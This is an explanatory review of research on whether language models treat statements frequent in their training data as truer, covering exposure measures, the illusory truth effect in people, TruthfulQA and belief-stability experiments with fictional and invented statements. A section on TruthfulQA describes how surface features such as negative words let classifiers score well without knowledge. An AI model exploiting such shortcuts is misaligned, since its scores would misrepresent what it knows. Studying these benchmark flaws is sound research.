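# Familiarity and truth in language models: whether statements seen in training are judged differently from new ones

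## What it means for a statement to be familiar to a model

A large language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It learns those probabilities from a very large collection of documents, much of it from the web, in which some statements occur many thousands of times and others never. Research on familiarity and truth examines whether this difference in frequency affects what a model accepts as true, how confident it is, and how easily it abandons an answer. The concern is that people repeat false statements too, so a model that accepts whatever appeared often in its training data will seem well informed until someone tests it on a popular error or an obscure fact.

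Exposure is how often a statement, or text about the same things, occurred in a model's training data. Familiarity is the effect of that exposure on the model. Most developers don't release their training data, so researchers usually have to estimate familiarity from a proxy such as perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts well. Researchers also use "belief" to mean a statement that a model accepts as true under some stated test, without implying anything about mental states.

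### Why training rewards frequency

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a training document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to give the token that actually came next a little more probability. The penalty at each point is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, and training reduces the average penalty.

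This calculation does not depend on whether the statements are true. Suppose the collection contains 100 sentences about where a certain politician was born, of which 90 name Lyon and 10 name Marseille, and nothing in the surrounding text distinguishes the two groups. If the model assigns probability q to Lyon and 1 − q to Marseille, its average penalty is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.9, wherever the politician was actually born. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) likewise say that in this first stage of training the model comes to approximate the distribution of its training text, including its errors and half-truths.

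In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of frequency directly. They gave three existing models extra training on facts about fictional people and varied how often the text linked a person to a particular fact. The more often a link appeared in the training text, the more the model favoured that person in later questions. The effect appeared in all three models, though it was about ten times as steep in one as in another.

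*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether models favour true answers over false ones that occur equally often. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each occurred exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and every error that could have been generated. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the correct one got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size, and roughly half of the shortfall disappeared when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. At equal frequency, then, a model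 can favour correct answers over random errors, at least in mathematics, where correct answers follow a pattern that random errors lack, but not necessarily over a consistent falsehood.

Training can also make a model sensitive to truth, because false statements tend to appear in the same documents. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked each reported event as certainly true, certainly false or less than certain. About 2.1% of the events marked as certain were false. If false events were distributed at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was roughly double that, at 0.09%. A model that can tell from one sentence that a document is unreliable can therefore predict the next sentence better.

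Ravfogel and colleagues analyzed a simplified world in which a fraction ρ of passages give correct facts and the rest give random ones. Telling the two apart reduces the information needed to predict the next fact by up to −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits, which peaks at one bit when half the passages are correct. "Correct" here means the answer that the training data usually give for a subject, so a model can learn in this way to recognize agreement with most of its training text. That agreement coincides with truth only where most of the text is right.

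### Wording, claim, names and style

A statement can be familiar to a model in at least four ways. Take "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France." The training data may contain this exact string of tokens. The claim may be familiar even in new wording, such as "Anyone looking for Eiffel's tower should try the French capital." The names may be familiar when the claim is not, as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in Lyon, France." Or only the style may be familiar, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," which is phrased like a gazetteer entry although neither place exists.

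Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) make almost the same distinctions in *FictionalQA*. Verbatim memorization means reproducing a training passage exactly, factual memorization means being able to use its content in new words, and stylistic memorization means reproducing a text's form with different content. They treat the frequency of a name separately, which earlier research had related to how well models answer questions about that name. Their experiments suggest that learning a text's wording differs in practice from learning its claims. They trained models on made-up events, presented either as compact lists of facts or as varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. The compact lists improved the models' answers to questions about the events the least, even though they stated the facts directly.

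Holding the claim fixed isolates the effect of wording more cleanly. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, inserted a randomly chosen one from each pair into the training data, and later checked to which of the two the model assigned the higher probability. Any systematic preference for the inserted version must come from its wording, since both versions make the same claim. To test whether models learn the claim itself, they trained models on many paraphrases of invented biographies. These models could still supply the personal details in response to new queries, so they had learned more than fixed strings. The same method failed on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model trained on paraphrases of a question did not go on to answer the original, so exposure to a claim in one form does not guarantee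 that a model can use it in another.

Researchers can also start with a familiar sentence and change its surface form. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does this with typos and with "Yoda speak", an unusual word order that preserves the meaning. It also uses negation, which reverses a sentence's truth value. The model's verdict should then change, so negated sentences need separate scoring.

Names are the hardest of the four to separate from claims, because two names can be familiar together. Tong and colleagues describe a model that was asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, even though he was associated with the All-Stars. They suggest that its training data tied "Warner Bros. Records" more strongly to Clapton than to Stewart, and that this link outweighed the explicit condition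 in the question.

### Familiar and true as separate properties

Crossing familiarity with truth gives four cells.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | The moon landing was a hoax. |
| Unfamiliar | Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday is in autumn. | The city of Palembang is in the Dominican Republic. |

Ordinary accuracy tests draw mostly on the Eiffel Tower cell and the Palembang cell, where a model that simply accepted whatever was familiar would score very well, so the other two cells are more informative. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that the open model DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Kalai, gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew. The paper's theory predicts this sort of failure. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly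 once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

People often write the sentence "the moon landing was a hoax" to reject it. Counting how often the sentence occurs therefore measures exposure to the claim, but not how often anyone asserted it.

A statement can be familiar to a model and still sound false. "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" is true but sounds absurd, and it may well be common in training data because it often appears in trivia lists. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can separate what is true from what sounds true. They gave a model obvious claims with correct labels, such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" (true) and "the Renaissance began in Japan" (false), and then asked it about surprising truths and common misconceptions.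 Performance rose and fell between successive saved versions of the same model, so it did not improve steadily with longer training.

Two kinds of statement fall outside the grid, and *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Fictional statements concern things that exist only in a published story or invented language. An example is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", about the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Web text is full of such material, so the statement is probably familiar, but it is not true of the world. Invented statements, such as the one about Norminsk, use names that the experimenters generated and intended to be absent from any model's training data. These statements are neither familiar nor true, although their style is very familiar.

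"Smallville is in Kansas" is true if it is prefixed with "in the stories", as a quiz about Superman takes for granted. Without that prefix, the sentence is about the real Kansas, which does not contain Superman's hometown. Writers often leave the prefix out, so a model sees the sentence far more often without it. Dies and colleagues therefore label fictional statements "neither true nor false", even when they are correct within their story, to keep the test on real-world truth. They regard this as especially important in medicine, where a remedy that works in a novel should not count as a treatment.

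### The statement under judgement and the statements around it

Researchers study two questions about familiarity that are easily confused. The first is whether a model judges familiar statements differently from unfamiliar ones. The second is whether it judges the same statement differently depending on whether the surrounding text is familiar. Dies and colleagues address the second. In their prompt experiments, the model always judges the same ordinary true statements, but the statements placed before them are fictional in one condition and invented in another. Their results provide little evidence about how a model would judge an unfamiliar statement on its own.

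A statement can also become familiar to a model through repetition inside a prompt. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) show a model five simulated social media feeds that all contain the same statement, and then ask it to rate that statement beside new ones. This familiarity comes from the last few hundred words and doesn't change the model's parameters. Whether it works like familiarity from training is an open question.

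### Reading a model from the inside

Most of these tests use a model's answers. Others use its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A model works in layers, and each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every token. To find out whether activations carry information about truth, researchers collect them for many statements already labeled true or false and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "true" if the sum exceeds a threshold. The researchers then test the probe on statements that were not used to fit it.

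A successful probe shows that the activations differ between the true and the false statements in the sample, but not that the model uses this difference when it answers. The difference may also reflect something other than truth. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that natural text mixes truth with style, topic and frequency. If the true statements in a sample are also the common ones, a probe that detects only familiarity will still separate them from the false ones.

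### Discrimination and readiness to say "true"

A model's accuracy can fall without the model becoming worse at telling true statements from false ones. For example, suppose a model accepts 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones, and after experimenters change the prompt, it accepts 60% of the true statements and 1% of the false ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 79.5%, and it no longer accepts at least a third of the true statements it used to accept, but its ability to tell true from false has not declined.

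Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two things that accuracy runs together. Imagine that each statement produces a score inside the model, that true statements score higher on average, and that the model answers "true" whenever the score passes a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the average score of true statements and that of false ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, one can compute this distance as

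d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted),

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it. Before the change d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and afterwards it is 0.25 − (−2.33) = 2.58. Discrimination has stayed near 2.6. The threshold has risen by about one standard deviation, so the model has become more reluctant to say "true" about anything. How much it needs before it says so is its readiness to say "true".

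Researchers who test only true statements cannot tell a loss of discrimination from a rise in the threshold, because they don't see whether the model has also stopped accepting some false statements. Also, d′ is sensitive to small changes when acceptance rates are near 0% or 100%. If the model had accepted 3% of false statements instead of 1%, d′ would have been 2.13, and with a hundred false statements that is a difference of two answers.

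### The illusory truth effect in people

The idea that familiarity might be mistaken for truth comes from experiments on people. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate their confidence that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements were plausible, but few college students were likely to know whether they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes a false one, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Participants gave ratings on three occasions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared each time. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others did not change. That looks like greater readiness to call familiar statements "true", with no sign of better discrimination between true and false ones.

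Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated its size at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They found no significant difference in the effect between true and false statements, or between exact repetition and repetition of the gist in other words, although only 16 of their 366 estimates concerned the gist. If that result holds up, repeating a claim can make it seem truer to people even when the wording changes. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept increasing with the number of repetitions.

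Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition makes statements seem truer even to people who know they are incorrect. However, Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements seem truer, and in the studies where participants learned at first exposure that a statement was false, repetition on average made it seem less true. For a model, it therefore matters whether the training text asserted the moon-landing claim or debunked it.

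The usual explanation is fluency. A repeated statement is easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber add that this habit has some justification, because ease and truth often go together in daily life. A rival explanation, which Ye and colleagues regard as compatible with fluency, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. In a language model, fluency might correspond to high probability, and links in memory to associations like the one between Clapton and Warner Bros. Records. These analogies do not show that the effect exists in models.

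Testing whether familiarity from training affects a model's truth judgments raises two problems that Hasher and colleagues did not face. The first is that a model might rate repeated statements higher on every scale, which would show a general preference for the familiar (psychologists call this mere exposure) rather than an effect specific to truth. Bouleimen and colleagues therefore ask their models to rate statements for importance, interest and sentiment as well as truth. The second, harder problem is that nobody assigned repetitions at random on the web, whereas in the human experiments the psychologists chose which statements to repeat. People presumably repeat true statements about capitals and kings more often than false ones, so a model that accepts familiar statements more readily may have learned more about the things people write about most.

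## Estimating exposure, and how it relates to accuracy

Researchers estimate a model's exposure to a statement by how often its wording occurs, how many people look up its subject, or how easily the model predicts it. These proxies measure different things, so the same statement can be familiar by one and unfamiliar by another.

### Counts in open training data

Researchers who want to count exposures directly often use OLMo, a family of language models with published training data, together with Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens. The search tool infini-gram counts how often any n-gram (a sequence of n tokens) occurs in such a collection.

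Counting exact matches misses paraphrases and includes coincidental matches. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured how common coincidental matches are. They used 3,610 questions from Google searches and nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web documents. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 of these documents by keyword search, kept those that contained the expected answer as a string, and had another language model check whether the surrounding passage answered the question. The string turned up for 73.9% of the questions, and 66.2% passed the check. One question that failed was who Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about. The expected answer is Rihanna, but the matching document mentions her only as someone who has worked with Icelandic musicians. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered about 20% of the questions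 that passed and 0.8% of the others, which suggests that the search missed few real answers.

Other researchers count mentions of people, places and things instead of strings. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that identifies what each mention refers to, then counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. This catches paraphrases, but a document that mentions both Marie Curie and Warsaw may never state that she was born there.

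The count also depends on what qualifies as a mention. The training collection described in *LMEnt* (2025) has 3.6 billion tokens and 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities, but only 115 million hyperlinks, so counting only links would miss most of the mentions. The links are also very unevenly distributed. Nearly 3.2 million entities have one to ten links, while about 13,000 have more than a thousand.

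When a model's training data is closed, researchers sometimes borrow counts from an open collection. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) explores whether Dolma counts can stand in for the training data of Llama and Qwen models, although the overlap between that data and Dolma is unknown. Borrowing probably works best for very common and very rare things, which are likely to be common or rare in any large sample of the web. Like all counts, borrowed counts include documents that debunk a claim, such as the claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

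### Page views

Popularity is easier to obtain. Mallen and colleagues (2022) used the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page, which is public and doesn't depend on the model. However, page views measure what people read rather than what they wrote, and they can jump because of a death or an election long after a model has finished training. They also give one number per subject, even though the training data may mention a popular singer's birthplace only twice.

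### Perplexity

Perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities but not to its training data. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after processing the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, their average is 1.386, and exp(1.386) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

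In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, published in October 2025, Haller and colleagues tested whether more frequent wording has lower perplexity. They made altered versions of a set of simple true and false statements, such as ones with typos, stray punctuation or unusual word order. For each version of the set, they calculated the average perplexity under an OLMo model. They also counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurs in Dolma, averaged those counts and took the logarithm. The two measures had a correlation of −0.69, so versions with rarer wording tended to have higher perplexity.

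This support is limited because the correlation rests on twelve data points, each an average over one version of the same dataset, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.2 to −0.9. Typos also both break up six-token sequences and raise a model's perplexity, regardless of what it saw in training. The check therefore shows that perplexity detects mangled text, but not that it can rank two well-formed statements, such as ones about the capitals of France and Burkina Faso, by how often each occurred. Another weakness is that the Dolma score averages counts before taking the logarithm, so a statement with one stock phrase that occurs 3,000 times and two sequences that never occur gets the same score as one with three sequences that occur 1,000 times each.

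Perplexity is a less reliable guide to exposure when statements are translated. When Haller and colleagues translated the statements into French and Spanish, nearly every token changed but perplexity did not measurably rise, even though probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones. A sentence can have low perplexity because the model handles the language well, even if that sentence was not in its training data. Length and format also affect perplexity, so *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), which defines rare statements as those to which a model gives low probability, compares only statements of similar length and format.

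An average over many tokens can also miss changes in the few that matter. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, trained a model to memorize 20 random codes, each inside a fixed template. They then trained it further on unrelated material and tracked its average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) over the first 20 tokens of each text. In one case, the average hardly changed even though the model failed to reproduce the code in 7 of 60 attempts, because the affected token came just after the first 20. In another, the average rose, but about 99% of the rise came from the introductory words, and the model still reproduced every code. Both cases come from one model, and the researchers chose them after seeing the results, so the cases do not show how often the problem occurs.

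### Probability of the object

One remedy is to look only at the tokens that carry the claim. Dies and colleagues took the object of each statement, such as "India" in "The city of Surat is located in India", and averaged the probabilities that a model gave to the object's tokens:

Fam(s) = (1/|O|) Σ pᵢ, summed over the tokens i in O,

where O is the set of object tokens in statement s. They published the results separately for 21 models. Averaging those figures gives the following table.

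| Mean probability of object tokens | True | False | Fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.219 | 0.214 | 0.171 | 0.021 |
| Medical indications | 0.362 | 0.352 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| Word definitions | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.035 | 0.004 |

True and false statements score almost alike in all three subjects, so a high score is not a sign of truth. The scores are similar partly because about half the statements in each group contain "not". "The city of Surat is not located in India" is false but names the correct country, while a true statement with "not" names a wrong one. Each group therefore contains about as many correct objects as wrong ones, and the averages would be close even if the models always rated the correct country as much more likely. For this reason, the table does not show that models rate Palembang as equally likely to be in the Dominican Republic and in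 Indonesia.

Fictional places score close to real ones and about eight times as high as invented ones. Fictional drugs score about a sixth as high as real ones and only twice as high as invented ones. This is probably because the score ignores the subject of the sentence. Many fictional towns in the dataset lie in real places: Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and Quahog is in Rhode Island. "Rhode Island" can be easy to predict even if the model has learned nothing about Quahog. Fictional drugs often treat fictional diseases, such as "Xenovirus Takis-B". In an experiment that compares fictional with invented statements, the difference in familiarity may therefore be large for cities and small for drugs. Drug statements that are correct within their story score higher, at 0.114, but that is less than a third of the score for true statements.

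Averaging token probabilities also favours long names. Suppose a model splits the name of a disease into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9. The last two are high because the first token makes the rest of the name easy to predict. The average is 0.60, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.0081.

### Membership inference and the model's own report

Membership inference tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, for instance by testing whether the model's loss on it is unusually low compared with similar texts that can't have been in the data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) treats this as part of a wider effort to infer training data from finished models, and found traces of term frequency in the models' internal representations. Membership isn't quite the right measure for research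 on truth, because it concerns one exact text, and a claim can be familiar from many paraphrases even if that text was never in the data. It also gives a yes or no rather than a count. Many of these methods rely on loss, so they share a problem with perplexity: formulaic text can score as familiar even if it wasn't in the training data.

Researchers can also ask the model whether it has seen a statement or whether the statement is true. Studies of inference usually estimate attestation (whether the training data assert a statement) this way. But the model's answer comes from the same parameters as the judgment they want to explain. If a model reports having seen any statement it rates as plausible, the "familiar" group will consist of statements it was already likely to accept, and familiarity will predict acceptance automatically. Such reports can also be wrong, as DeepSeek-V3's answers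 about Kalai's birthday were.

### Choosing famous fiction or inventing names

Researchers who cannot measure exposure can try to control it by choosing what to ask about. Dies and colleagues took fictional places from Wikipedia lists, fictional drugs and diseases from sources that include a fan-written encyclopedia and a mock medical guide, and fictional words from Roald Dahl's Gobblefunk and the constructed languages Dothraki and Na'vi. For the invented statements, they used a program that generates names from the letter patterns of existing ones, then removed names that turned up in databases or web searches.

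This avoids the circularity of asking the model, but it only ranks statements roughly by exposure, without measuring how much each one had. Bikini Bottom and a disease from a mock medical guide both count as familiar, though Bikini Bottom is much more famous. An invented name can also have familiar parts, as the drug name "Clith Fire" does. A more serious problem is that fictional statements differ from newly invented ones in more than exposure. A model that has seen Bikini Bottom mentioned many times has probably also learned that it belongs to a cartoon, so it may treat a statement about it differently because it recognizes the fiction, not because the words are familiar.

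### Are answers about frequent facts more accurate?

With almost all of these proxies, researchers have found that models do better on frequent facts. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model's ability to answer a question was related to the number of training documents about it. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models of that time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant training documents. According to *CoLoTa* (2025), Mallen and colleagues also found in 2022 that models were worse at memorizing facts about less popular subjects.

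*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in training. It compared the logarithm of a fact's estimated frequency with the probability that the model recalled the fact correctly. More frequent facts were more likely to be recalled across the languages tested. This relationship was visible early in training and became more pronounced later, which fits the idea that a model learns the most repeated facts first.

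Gu and colleagues sorted the questions for nanochat by the number of documents that passed their check, from "rare" (1 to 5) to "high" (51 or more). Accuracy more than doubled from the rare group to the high group for the models with about 2 billion parameters, but not for the smallest models, which have 561 million. Gu and colleagues suggest that such small models lack the capacity to memorize the answers. The smallest models got fewer than 1% of the answerable Google questions exactly right, so their accuracy was too low to show much effect of frequency.

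They also gave the models a passage from the training data that contained the answer. This raised the accuracy of one model with 2.2 billion parameters from 25% to 50% on the Google questions. The answer's frequency in the training data then mattered less, but the models still did better when the answer was frequent. Exposure thus appears to affect both what a model can recall and how well it uses a text it is given.

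The open-data evidence comes mostly from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose training data outsiders cannot search. Larger models get many more rare facts right, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes failures on such facts as persistent even though average performance has improved with scale.

For closed models, researchers must use less direct measures of exposure. In *In Search of the Long-Tail*, GPT-4 was 21% worse at spotting incorrect statements when the statements were improbable than when they were probable, and the gap was larger for the two other models tested. This result is harder to interpret than one based on counts from training data, because a low probability may mean that a fact appeared rarely in training or that the model learned it badly. In the second case, it is unsurprising that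 the model also judges the fact badly.

### Why the correlation does not settle the question

Most of these studies count only support for the correct answer. In *NanoKnow*, a question whose correct answer appears in 60 documents belongs to the highest group even if 600 other documents give a wrong answer. The earlier example of the politician from Lyon or Marseille suggests that the share of documents giving the correct answer matters as well as their number. Leaving out wrong answers makes little difference on ordinary quiz questions, where they are usually rare and scattered, but it could reverse the result on questions with a popular wrong answer.

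Frequent statements are also mostly true, at least among those that end up in tests. Suppose a test contains 500 frequent statements, of which 480 are true, and 500 rare ones, of which 250 are true. A rule that accepts everything frequent and rejects everything rare is right about 96% of the frequent statements and 50% of the rare ones. Its accuracy rises steeply with frequency, even though it uses only frequency to judge them. This reliance on frequency shows only in the 20 frequent falsehoods and the 250 rare truths, all of which the rule gets wrong.

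This problem remains even with causal evidence. According to *CoLoTa*, Kandpal and colleagues found a causal relationship between the number of relevant documents and accuracy. But if more documents supporting an answer make a model more likely to give it, the same should be true when the answer is false. Tong and colleagues' experiment with fictional people suggests this, since models favoured whichever link the text repeated most. To find out whether models track truth as well as frequency, researchers need cases where a false answer appears more often than the true one.

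### Frequent falsehoods and TruthfulQA

The best-known collection of such cases is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced in 2021. Its 817 questions invite popular errors. For example, one asks what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through the digestive system, but a model that imitates what people say might answer that watermelons grow in the stomach. Lin and her colleagues call such errors imitative falsehoods. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark for made-up answers, describes these falsehoods as frequent in training data, though this is inferred from how common the misconceptions are rather than from a count.

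When TruthfulQA came out, large models such as GPT-3 did worse on it than smaller ones. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) attribute this to larger models being better at reproducing the errors in their training text. This would be expected if models follow frequency regardless of truth. By January 2025, the pattern had disappeared. The most capable models often scored highest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Even models with only the first stage of training now seemed to improve with size. Models trained further as assistants did much better than first-stage models of similar general ability.

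So a model that has often seen a falsehood in training won't necessarily repeat it. The improvement has at least three possible causes, and the scores don't separate them. Larger models may be better at telling reliable documents from unreliable ones, the later training may teach models to avoid popular errors, or the models may have seen the corrections, including TruthfulQA's own answers, which have been public since 2021.

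Critics have also questioned whether a high score on TruthfulQA requires knowledge. In the original multiple-choice version, each question had one correct answer and four or five wrong ones, and several of the wrong ones were often paraphrases of each other. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The benchmark's designers responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one wrong one. They argue that models had probably not exploited the flaw, because nearly all of them did better with two options than with the longer list. This is weak evidence, since guessing succeeds half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or more.

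The new version has a different flaw, which is that its correct answers can often be identified without the question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six simple features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negative words. It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy. Most of that accuracy came from negative words. For example, "nothing" occurs in 61 of the correct answers and in none of the wrong ones. They also cite a language model with 4 billion parameters that reached 83% from the answers alone, although such a model may partly be using facts about the world learned in training.

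The top score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, below the six-feature classifier's score. The two scores measure different things, and the top model had only 8 billion parameters, so the leaderboard is weak evidence about the best current systems. It does show that a score in that range means little. *HalluLens* adds that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date, which can penalize a model for a correct answer.

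Namjoo and colleagues caution that the negative words are not simply a mistake, because the right response to a popular myth is often "no" or "nothing happens". But this means a model can do well by becoming more reluctant to accept claims in general, without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. They demonstrated a related problem with 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negative words and the true answer is a plain assertion. A classifier they trained on TruthfulQA, using the activations of a small Llama model, had largely learned to recognize the style of a correction, and it was right on only 26.7% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

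To fix this, they removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern. The six-feature classifier scored only 52.2% on the remaining 476 pairs. The Llama-based classifier, retrained on those 476, rose to 45.0% on the new pairs, still below chance. The shorter set ranks 14 open models in much the same order as the full set. But it still consists of popular errors, so a model that distrusted every popular claim could do well on it. A test of familiarity therefore also has to include popular claims that are true.

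## Fictional and invented statements placed in the prompt

Each question in TruthfulQA concerns a different claim, with its own history of people asserting, denying and joking about it. Dies and colleagues avoid this complication in their prompt experiments by having models judge the same ordinary truths at baseline, with 100 fictional statements in the prompt, and with 100 invented ones. If the number of truths a model stops accepting differs between the two sets, the added statements should be the cause, but it is harder to establish whether their familiarity is responsible.

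The study has several versions with different results. Dies and colleagues first posted it in November 2025 as *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, using only probes. A January 2026 revision added the prompt experiments, with 16 models. The current version tests 21 models and adds a second set of invented statements.

### Measuring whether a belief survives

The method, called P-StaT, builds on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief. According to this theory, finding a statement likely isn't enough for believing it. The statement must also remain likely in light of the other things that the believer has not ruled out. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, write the condition for a stable belief P as

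Pr(P | x) > t for every x that the believer does not disbelieve,

where Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the lowest probability that counts as belief. Suppose P is "Surat is in India" and x is "Norminsk is in Jamoates". Norminsk has nothing to do with Surat, so someone who learned x should remain as sure of P as before.

In the prompt experiments, P-StaT widens the range of statements the model is to treat as true and checks whether the model still accepts P, without calculating these conditional probabilities. If the model stops accepting P, the change counts as a retraction. If it accepts a truth it did not accept before, the change counts as an expansion. Dies and colleagues regard retractions as the more serious instability because the model withdraws something it had accepted.

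### The statements

The experiments cover three subjects, chosen partly because they differ in how clearly their statements are true or false. City locations are the clearest. Medical indications (which drug treats which condition) depend more on context, and word definitions leave the most room for interpretation because many words have several senses. Each subject has between 2,400 and 3,000 true statements and a similar number of false ones, about half of them with "not". All follow fixed templates, such as "[drug] is (not) indicated for the treatment of [disease]".

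Dies and colleagues wrote the fictional statements with the same templates. The cities come from literature, film, radio, television, comics, animation and games, and each had to be in an identifiable region. If a city was in several nested regions, they used the smallest, so Quahog, the town in the cartoon *Family Guy*, is in Rhode Island rather than the United States. They paired a fictional drug with a fictional disease only if the source described a treatment. Their sources included a mock medical guide, *The Thackery T. Lambshead Pocket Guide to Eccentric & Discredited Diseases*, and a list of fictional medicines on a chemistry website. They dropped any word from Dahl, Dothraki or Na'vi that also exists in a natural language, since a multilingual model might give it its ordinary meaning.

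This produced 700 statements about cities, 804 about medicine and 2,448 about words. The experiments use them in two conditions, one with the whole set and one with only the statements that are correct within their story.

With computer-generated names, the same templates yield invented statements such as "Alumil is indicated for the treatment of reticers" and "Dostab is a scencer".

The original invented names imitate real ones. When Dies and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent letters, the true, false and invented statements had almost the same distribution, but the fictional statements had a different one, especially among the words. A difference between the invented and fictional conditions might therefore have come from spelling. To address this, the current version adds a second invented set that follows the letter patterns of the fictional names.

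### The models and the prompt

The 21 open models come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They were released between February 2024 and March 2025 and have from about 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nine are base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. The other twelve were trained further as chat assistants, and two of these are versions of Llama adapted for medicine.

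Dies and colleagues ask the model whether a statement is true, false or neither, with a letter for each option. Their prompt contains no worked examples. They measure the probability the model gives to each letter, so they do not have to interpret free text. They also measure how much probability goes to anything else. This lets them test base models, which often continue a text instead of answering a question.

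At baseline, the model should not treat any fictional or invented statement as true. In the other conditions, the prompt includes 100 context statements that make one of the fictional or invented sets count as true as well. A further condition, Noise, is a control without meaningful content.

Let T be the set of true statements in the test, B₀ the ones that the model accepts at baseline, and B₁ the ones that it accepts with the added context. Then

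retraction rate = |B₀ \ B₁| / |B₀|

expansion rate = |B₁ \ B₀| / |T \ B₀|

The bars stand for the number of statements in a set, and B₀ \ B₁ contains the statements in B₀ that are not in B₁. The retraction rate is the share of accepted truths that the model stops accepting, and the expansion rate is the share of unaccepted truths that it starts accepting. Only the answer "true" counts as acceptance, so a change from "true" to either "neither" or "false" is a retraction.

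### How many truths the models gave up

For cities, the median retraction rate across the 21 models is higher with the two invented sets (0.51 and 0.53) than with the full fictional set (0.27) or the statements that are correct in their story (0.17). For word definitions, the median is also higher with the invented sets (0.49 and 0.67) than with the fictional ones (0.34 and 0.29).

After 100 statements about places like Norminsk, a typical model stops accepting about half of the city locations it accepted before. With the fictional context, it stops accepting between a sixth and a quarter of them.

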